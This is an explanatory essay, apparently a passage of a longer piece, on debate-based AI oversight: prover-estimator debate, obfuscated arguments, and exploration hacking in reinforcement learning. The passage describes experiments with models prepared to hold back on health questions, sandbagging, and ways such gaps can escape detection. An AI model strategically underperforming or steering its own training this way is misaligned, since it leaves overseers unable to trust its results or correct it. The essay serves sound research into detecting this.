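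The difference grows quickly in larger arguments. Suppose each claim rests on ten subclaims, and the argument goes down six levels to a million basic steps. If every subclaim has to be true, $\rho$ is 10, and training needs on the order of $10^6$ debates to get a useful signal. If all ten are true but a claim needs only a majority of them, $\rho$ is 2, and training needs on the order of $2^6$, or 64, debates.

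### What happens to unstable arguments

If an honest prover has only arguments that are too unstable for the chosen $\rho$, it can't reliably earn the reward for a correct answer. The developer sees a low average payoff and should conclude that training hasn't worked on those questions, so the protocol gives no answer the developer can trust. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* treats this as a loss of usefulness, not safety, because the limit on a dishonest prover's payoff doesn't depend on stability.

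This is safe only if the overseer handles a missing answer properly. She can refuse to release a program if the prover tries and fails to show that it is correct, but if the prover was trying to show that it contains a flaw, she shouldn't take the failure as evidence that the program is sound.

The paper suggests handling some exact arguments separately. Models could write mathematical subclaims as proofs that a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on scientific evidence or judgement. A program's correctness often involves both kinds of claim. One wrong sign can ruin a calculation, but twenty varied tests may support a module even if one is badly designed.

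According to Brown-Cohen and Irving, stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support a true claim, because a majority vote among them cancels out occasional errors. But somebody has to know that the evidence is independent. Twenty tests written from the same mistaken specification could all pass on a faulty program. The post leaves open how often people can find independent evidence in practice, and whether stable arguments exist under weaker conditions.

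The limit on a dishonest prover applies to an average over many questions, so the payoff in one debate doesn't settle whether that answer was right. The proof also shows that a good enough estimator exists but doesn't give developers a way to build one. The proof starts with an estimator that treats all combinations as equally likely, then corrects its probabilities until the prover can't tell them from the truth. Each correction requires the right answers, which developers don't have, so in practice ordinary training would have to find such an estimator.

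The estimator may also be expensive. The proof limits its size to the order of

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2},$$

where $n$ is the length of the question. Because of the middle term, each extra subclaim in a split multiplies the limit by about eight. Take the million-step argument with $\rho = 2$ and a target above 95% correct answers. Leaving out constant factors, the limit is about $6 \times 10^{19}$ times $n$, far more than it would take to check all million steps. Another level would make the argument ten times longer but the limit only about five times larger, so the theoretical advantage appears only for vastly bigger arguments. A trained estimator might need much less than this worst-case figure, but nothing in the theorem guarantees it.

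The theorem's main proof failed in the first version because that version defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one subclaim given the answers to earlier ones. The corrected version uses each subclaim's overall probability and has the estimator give probabilities for whole combinations of subclaims. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and became co-authors.

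### Whether the result solves the original problem

Beth Barnes, who had worked on the physics debates, replied to the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving in 2025. She praised the mathematics but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also called the paper's title a bit misleading.

Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the debate safety case, asked Barnes why the result hadn't changed her view. He could understand it if she already knew that obfuscation threatened only the protocol's usefulness, but he expected that to be news to most people who knew about the problem. Barnes answered that she had always seen it that way. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty is accepting honest arguments that look the same, and she didn't think the new protocol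 solved the examples in the original 2020 post.

Barnes saw two ways the problem might still be manageable. First, obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to build or because an honest debater can usually find a short, stable argument. She suspected that the honest debaters in her experiments could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Second, researchers might find a protocol that shows whether the debaters could locate a flaw if there was one. The judge could then trust an unstable mathematical proof when the debaters can quickly test any step, without also trusting the claim that a huge number has no factors.

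Irving agreed with her assessment. He said most debate experiments since the physics work had been too underpowered to detect obfuscation, and he hoped for more human experiments and for datasets designed to elicit the problem. Barnes wanted experiments to test whether judges reach the right answer very reliably. By that standard, the gains of a few percentage points in some debate studies would be little evidence of whether the problem has gone away.

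Pfau proposed one such dataset, in which the debaters would see a textbook proof hidden from the judge and argue about whether it uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. A dishonest debater could describe a valid proof that differs from the one in the book, so checking the logic of the described proof wouldn't settle the question. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and it isn't obvious what would count as independent evidence of either.

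Irving was still cautious a year later. When Tom Reed interviewed him for 80,000 Hours on 29 June 2026, he described the physics debates and said, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." He thought any method that uses AI systems to help supervise other AI systems had a good chance of running into it once the systems worked beyond the level humans can reliably check. He also said current models can manage only a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning before their accuracy declines, whereas people can debate for hours. If so, the absence of obfuscated arguments in short AI debates is weak evidence that stronger models won't produce them.

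In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presented a protocol that is simpler to run and has worst-case guarantees. It also returns to a stronger kind of equilibrium, in which an honest strategy doesn't depend on what the opponent does. Three months earlier, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* had suggested that guarantees might have to be about averages, so the new protocol is an advance if the proof holds up. But it handles exactly the same class of stable problems, so Barnes's main objection still applies. An honest prover whose only argument is a long chain in which every step matters still has no efficient way to win.

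## Checking whether training made the model search

Theorems about debate describe its equilibria, but they don't show that training reaches one. A critic that never tries a winning counterargument earns no reward for it and doesn't learn to use it.

A small invented game shows how training can stop too early. A solver submits a program with a bug in its refund code, and the solver can leave the bug or repair it. A critic can test refunds or skip them. Neither testing nor repairing carries a penalty. The table gives the critic's chance of winning.

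| | Critic skips refunds | Critic tests refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Solver leaves the bug | 20% | 70% |
| Solver repairs the bug | 20% | 20% |

In every equilibrium of this game, the solver repairs the bug, because otherwise the critic could gain by testing refunds. But suppose training starts with a solver that leaves the bug and a critic that tests refunds in one debate out of a million. Over 100,000 training debates, the chance that the critic tests refunds even once is

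$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

Nine times out of ten, the critic never discovers that testing refunds helps it win, and the solver never loses a debate over the bug. The critic's win rate stays at 20%, and the developer sees two models that have stopped improving.

UK AISI notes that learning theory can show when training will get close to the best result, but only for convex problems, which roughly means that every downhill path leads to the same lowest point, and training a neural network isn't convex. Buhl and colleagues therefore argue separately that debate training has reached a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help either player, and that this is roughly a global equilibrium, where no change would help much. Their evidence for the second claim is weak. Computers can quickly find equilibria in games small enough to write out as a table, but a debate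 is too large for that. They name exploration hacking as the main risk, but say this is mostly a hunch. Training could also get stuck at a local equilibrium without exploration hacking, and they have no good evidence against that either.

### Deliberate and ordinary under-exploration

Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, define exploration hacking as a model strategically altering its exploration during reinforcement learning to influence the outcome of training. Their formal version has two conditions:

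- On a substantial share of the training tasks, the model hardly ever makes the kind of attempt that the developer wants to strengthen.
- The model is nevertheless able to make such attempts. It would do so if the developer reworded the task slightly, or changed the model's weights by a small amount.

A critic meets the second condition if it tests refunds when the request mentions "money returned to customers" but not when it mentions "refunds". If it can't write a working refund test under any wording, it probably doesn't meet the condition, and it fails to test refunds because it lacks the ability.

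Neither condition requires intent, although the definition in words requires a strategy. The arithmetic model in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, which could finish solution paths that it no longer started, might meet both conditions without a strategy. To call the gap exploration hacking, an overseer needs further evidence of a reason for it, such as written reasoning in which the model decides to hold back. In experiments by Jang and colleagues, models that had been prepared to hold back on certain tasks kept doing so through reinforcement learning, although monitoring could detect them and training on good examples quickly recovered the missing ability.

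A model can under-explore without intending to, because it may give good attempts a very low probability from the start. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied this in a mathematical model of language-model training. In that setting, how efficiently a model can learn depends on its coverage, meaning how much probability it gives to good answers before training. Foster and colleagues also proved that changing only the training procedure can't match the guarantees of a method that spends extra computation searching through the original model's answers. An honest critic could therefore fail to learn refund testing even with a perfect judge and a well-designed reward.

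The cause affects what the developer should do next. A hint or a few worked examples may be enough for an honest critic, but a critic that is deliberately holding back may also be misleading its developer elsewhere. No one has an exploration guarantee, but one would cover both cases because it concerns only whether the model is getting less reward than it could. Buhl and colleagues consider this a major advantage because they don't have to define or detect scheming.

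### Five conditions for removing a bad habit

In September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues published two posts about exploration hacking in debate. One reports experiments, and the other breaks down how reinforcement learning removes an unwanted behaviour into five steps. The steps have to happen in order, and the behaviour can survive if any of them fails, whether or not the model intends it to. For a critic that skips refunds, a trainer could check each step as follows.

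1. The situation occurs in training. The training programs have to include some with refund code, which the trainer can count.
2. The model sometimes departs from the behaviour. The critic has to test refunds in at least a few attempts, and the trainer can look for these in the computer's logs.
3. The reward changes. Attempts that test refunds have to earn more than attempts that don't, so the trainer compares the two averages.
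4. The policy updates. Training has to turn that difference in reward into a change in the critic, which should start testing refunds more often on the same programs.
5. The update generalises. The critic also has to test refunds in programs that it never saw in training, which the trainer can check with fresh planted flaws.

Losses at each step can leave very few reviews that teach a critic to search. Suppose a critic does 10,000 training reviews, and 5% of them, or 500, involve refunds. It tests the refund code in 2% of those, or ten reviews. The judge credits the critic's findings in five of the ten. In two of those five, every other attempt at the same program also earns full reward by finding some other flaw, so testing refunds gives no advantage. That leaves three reviews out of 10,000 that taught the critic to test refunds.

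Brown and colleagues sum up the third condition as the covariance between reward and the unwanted behaviour, a measure of how closely the two move together. If the critic skips refunds with probability $s$, this covariance is

$$s(1-s)\,(\bar r_{\text{skip}} - \bar r_{\text{test}}),$$

where $\bar r_{\text{skip}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{test}}$ are the average rewards for skipping and for testing. It is zero if the critic always skips refunds, and also if the judge pays the same either way. With average rewards of 0.3 for skipping and 0.8 for testing, it is about −0.01 when the critic skips 98% of the time and −0.125 when it skips half the time. The pressure to change is therefore weakest when the habit is strongest, and a trainer who gets the critic to test refunds more often at the beginning, for instance with worked examples, makes all the later training more effective.

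Ordinary training settings can make the fourth condition fail. Many training methods limit how much one batch of attempts can change the model, so a rare success has only a small effect. Many also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, which helps preserve any bad habit it started with. In a long debate with one reward at the end, training may not identify which steps led to it.

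Brown and colleagues also warn that penalties can make a behaviour subtler instead of rarer, since a judge penalises only what it detects. If the judge flags skipped tests less often, the trainer still has to check whether the critic is running more tests or just writing more convincing reports. She can do this with planted flaws and the computer's own log, provided neither affects the reward.

### A critic that let false health claims pass

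In their first experiment, Brown and colleagues tested the third condition by varying how reliably a judge penalised a bad habit. A fixed model answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of many academic and professional subjects, and gave false answers to half of them. A small critic, Llama 3.1 8B, then agreed or disagreed with each answer. The critic began with a habit of accepting false health claims, although it was capable on other subjects. The researchers used only questions that the critic's underlying model answered correctly when asked directly, so a lack of knowledge did not explain why the critic accepted false claims.

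The judge gave a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, except when the critic accepted a false health claim. In that case, the judge gave 0 with probability $c$ and 1 otherwise. Rejecting a false claim always received 1, so the correct verdict was the best choice at every value of $c$. The critic couldn't succeed by rejecting everything, because half of the answers were true.

| $c$ | Average reward for accepting a false health claim | Average loss from accepting it | Standard deviation of the reward |
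|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At the start, the critic caught 8% of false health claims. After 6,380 training steps under the perfect judge ($c = 1$), it caught about 74% and was still improving. A control critic without the habit had levelled off near 90% well before then. The 74% comes from only about 54 questions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 61% and 84%. The critic needed roughly 5,000 steps to get back to the 56% that the original model caught with no training.

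These figures come from fairly favourable conditions. Brown and colleagues used a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization that discourages wrong answers even when every attempt in the group is wrong. The standard version can't do this, so training with it might have taken even longer.

The weaker the judge, the further the critic lagged behind the control. Brown and colleagues think the smaller penalty explains most of this, but a lower $c$ also makes the reward noisier relative to the penalty, and their experiment can't separate the two effects. The gap kept growing below $c = 0.5$, even though the noise itself is greatest at that value. This seems to support their view but doesn't rule out noise as the cause, because at $c = 0.1$ the standard deviation is still three times the average loss the critic is trying to learn from. A judge that always gave a reward of exactly $1 - c$ for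 accepting a false health claim would separate the two effects. Brown and colleagues haven't run that test, but they mention unpublished follow-up work in which a noise-free judge that never penalised certain inputs also delayed recovery.

Brown and colleagues also tried two language models as judges, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. The critic recovered slightly less with these judges than with artificial judges that caught the same share of its mistakes. This may be because a language model keeps making the same mistake on the same questions, so the critic never loses anything by accepting those claims. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, several different judges should help more than several copies of one.

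The experiment tests the reporting requirement more than the search requirement, because the critic could recognise the false claims from memory and only had to object to them. A critic that has to write and run a refund test before it learns anything would probably depart from its habit by chance much less often.

### Longer debates and uneven recovery

In the second experiment, Brown and colleagues trained both debaters, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for each role. The proposer answered an MMLU question, and the critic replied with its own answer. In longer debates, they took further turns, and either could change its answer. Both models initially gave wrong answers in every subject. During training, the researchers prepared them to keep holding back on health and medical questions and to answer normally on everything else. Training covered about 33,000 debates, of which roughly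 4,600 (14%) were about health.

Accuracy on other subjects recovered towards the original model's level, so the training worked. Accuracy on health questions recovered much more slowly. Adding rounds slowed recovery a little on other subjects and considerably more on health. Unlike in the first experiment, the choice of judge made little difference.

At first this looked like successful exploration hacking, but the evidence didn't fit. The debaters were bad at holding back. They often gave away their reasons for choosing a wrong answer, and the judges penalised them for it. Brown and colleagues went through the five conditions:

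- Health questions were in the training set by design.
- Transcripts showed that the debaters often failed to hold back convincingly.
- A separate language model labelled features of the transcripts, and the researchers compared these labels with the rewards. The answers that came from holding back on health earned less than other wrong answers did.
- The debaters held back less often as training went on, so the policy was updating.

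This left the fifth condition. The researchers had earlier suspected the two debaters of cooperating, but the debaters agreed less often on health questions than on others. A single reward at the end of a long debate might explain why longer debates slowed learning in general, but probably not why health questions suffered so much more.

The researchers changed the share of health questions in training to test whether the updates were failing to generalise. They also repeated the training with debaters that were equally inaccurate at the start but weren't trying to hold back.

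| Health questions in training | Debaters holding back on health | Debaters not holding back |
|---|---|---|
| None | other subjects recover, health barely improves | both recover |
| About 14% | health recovers much more slowly | both recover |
| Half | both recover at the same rate | both recover |

When the debaters weren't holding back, practice on other subjects improved their health answers almost as much as practice on health did. Very little carried over when they were holding back, so answers to each kind of question improved only with practice on that kind, and the usual mix included little practice on health. Brown and colleagues call this generalisation splitting. The closest earlier result they know of is in the paper *Sleeper Agents*, where an unwanted behaviour tied to certain inputs survived safety training that didn't include those inputs.

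A trainer can't rely on a rising average to detect a problem like this. If accuracy reached 80% on other subjects but stayed at 30% on health, the average for the usual mix would still be 73%. To check a code reviewer, she would have to plant flaws in each kind of module and track the results separately. Some low scores could be due to chance, so she would need to retest those kinds of module with fresh flaws. With 50 kinds of module, 20 planted flaws in each and a true recall of 70% everywhere, there is a 58% chance that at least one kind will score 45% or lower.

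Training on equal shares also worked only because the researchers knew that health was the affected subject. A developer wouldn't usually know where to divide the questions, and Brown and colleagues don't present the change as a realistic remedy. They say that diagnosing the problem took them a long time, even though they had created it themselves.

Both experiments used small models and multiple-choice questions, which are very different from the long, open-ended work that debate is meant to help people judge. Each tested only one kind of prepared model, and neither tested realistic ways of preventing the problem. Brown and colleagues accept that generalisation splitting may not be the best explanation. The results are good evidence that training can leave one bad habit nearly intact while improving everything else, but they don't show how often this happens in models that nobody has prepared.

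### Looking for strategies the model left untried

An exploration guarantee can be written as an inequality. Let $V$ be the critic's average reward, and let $V^*$ be the most it could earn against the same opponent with some strategy that a stated amount of extra search or training could find. The developer wants to show that

$$V^* - V \le \delta$$

for some small $\delta$. She can measure $V$, but she doesn't know $V^*$. If she finds a better strategy, she knows the gap is at least as large as the improvement. Not finding one tells her little unless she has reason to think that her search would have succeeded. In their 2025 safety case, Buhl and colleagues list several ways to look for the gap, which they call early ideas, and none of them is established.

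One check is to sample repeatedly from a weaker model that the developer trusts to be trying. Suppose the trained critic wins 20% of debates. A single critique from the trusted model wins only 15%, but if the developer takes 64 critiques and keeps the one the judge rates highest, it wins 45%. That is 25 percentage points more than the trained critic, so more training should probably have achieved the same gain. This assumes that extra attempts and extra training lead to similar improvements, which may not be true for every task.

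The result could mislead in either direction. If the trusted model never tests refunds, the best of its 64 critiques may win no more often than the trained critic's, and the developer sees no gap. The judge's mistakes can also create a gap that isn't real. If the judge accepts an invented flaw 2% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 64 invented flaws is $1 - 0.98^{64}$, or about 73%. The trained critic would then appear to be forgoing reward when it had only avoided inventing flaws. Buhl and colleagues note that exploration guarantees are much less useful when the developer doesn't trust the reward.

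Sampling 64 critiques for every program also takes a lot of compute. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a list of research problems for outside researchers, suggests training another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. A reliable prediction close to zero would suggest that the critic had nothing left to try that would earn much more reward. But the predictor has to learn from cases in which someone explored further and recorded the result, so it would be least reliable for strategies that everyone had overlooked. If nobody tested refunds in those cases, for example, it would have no basis for predicting that refund tests would earn reward.

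Another proposal is to hold one debater fixed and continue training its opponent. If the fixed debater's reward doesn't fall much, Buhl and colleagues count that as evidence that it wasn't exploration hacking. But a stable reward shows only that the opponent couldn't easily find a weakness in how the fixed debater plays, and the fixed debater may still have a better strategy available. In the refund game, a developer could hold the critic that skips refunds fixed and retrain the solver. The critic wins 20% of the time whether or not the solver repairs the bug, so its reward doesn't fall and it passes the test, even though it could win 70% of the time with a better strategy.

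The developer would learn more by also doing the reverse, freezing the solver that leaves the bug and retraining the critic. If the critic's win rate rises from 20% to 70%, the original pair was not at equilibrium. If it stays at 20%, the critic may have again failed to try refund tests. Starting from a different model, or giving the critic some examples of unusual tests, would make that failure less likely. The developer also has to confirm that the extra wins come from real flaws, because further training against a frozen solver gives the critic more time to learn what fools the judge.

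The remaining proposals involve looking inside the model. In perturbation analysis, researchers make small changes to the weights, or calculate the effect of adding certain training examples, and see how the reward changes. If a few examples of refund tests would raise the critic's reward by an unusually large amount, the critic probably has an ability that training has left unused. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, hopes that good performance that stays stable under the right kinds of change could give some confidence that a model isn't exploration hacking. But a critic might need a large change to its weights before it tested refunds, and small changes wouldn't reveal that. A big improvement doesn't prove deliberate avoidance either, since some of the honest models in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging contest also improved with a little training.

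Pfau also suggests searching for inputs close to the training tasks on which the model would behave differently. For the refund critic, this might be a slightly reworded request that makes the critic test refunds immediately. Finding one would show that the critic had the ability all along. There are too many possible wordings to try, so he thinks an efficient search would need access to the model's internals. A third approach would use an explanation of how the model works internally to estimate whether training stopped at an equilibrium or because the model had failed to explore. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that new methods for looking inside models will be necessary, and Pfau said in April 2025 that "we're pretty far from such results".

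In August 2025, UK AISI listed repeated sampling, prediction and retraining against a fixed opponent among the problems it wanted researchers to work on. In its learning theory agenda, it also asks whether researchers can use theory to detect that a model is stuck at a local minimum, and whether some learning rate would guarantee that debate training converges to honesty. The 2026 experiments by Jang and colleagues and by Brown and colleagues give researchers prepared models on which to test the proposals, though they don't provide such a guarantee.

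A developer could take ten critics with known gaps and ten without, and see how many of each a method flags. If it flags nine of the first group and one of the second, it has some value as a warning. But with only ten critics in the first group, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 60%, rather than the 90% observed. The developer would also have to assume that the gaps researchers create resemble those that arise in ordinary training. The generalisation splitting that surprised Brown and colleagues is a reason to doubt that researchers have thought of every kind of gap.
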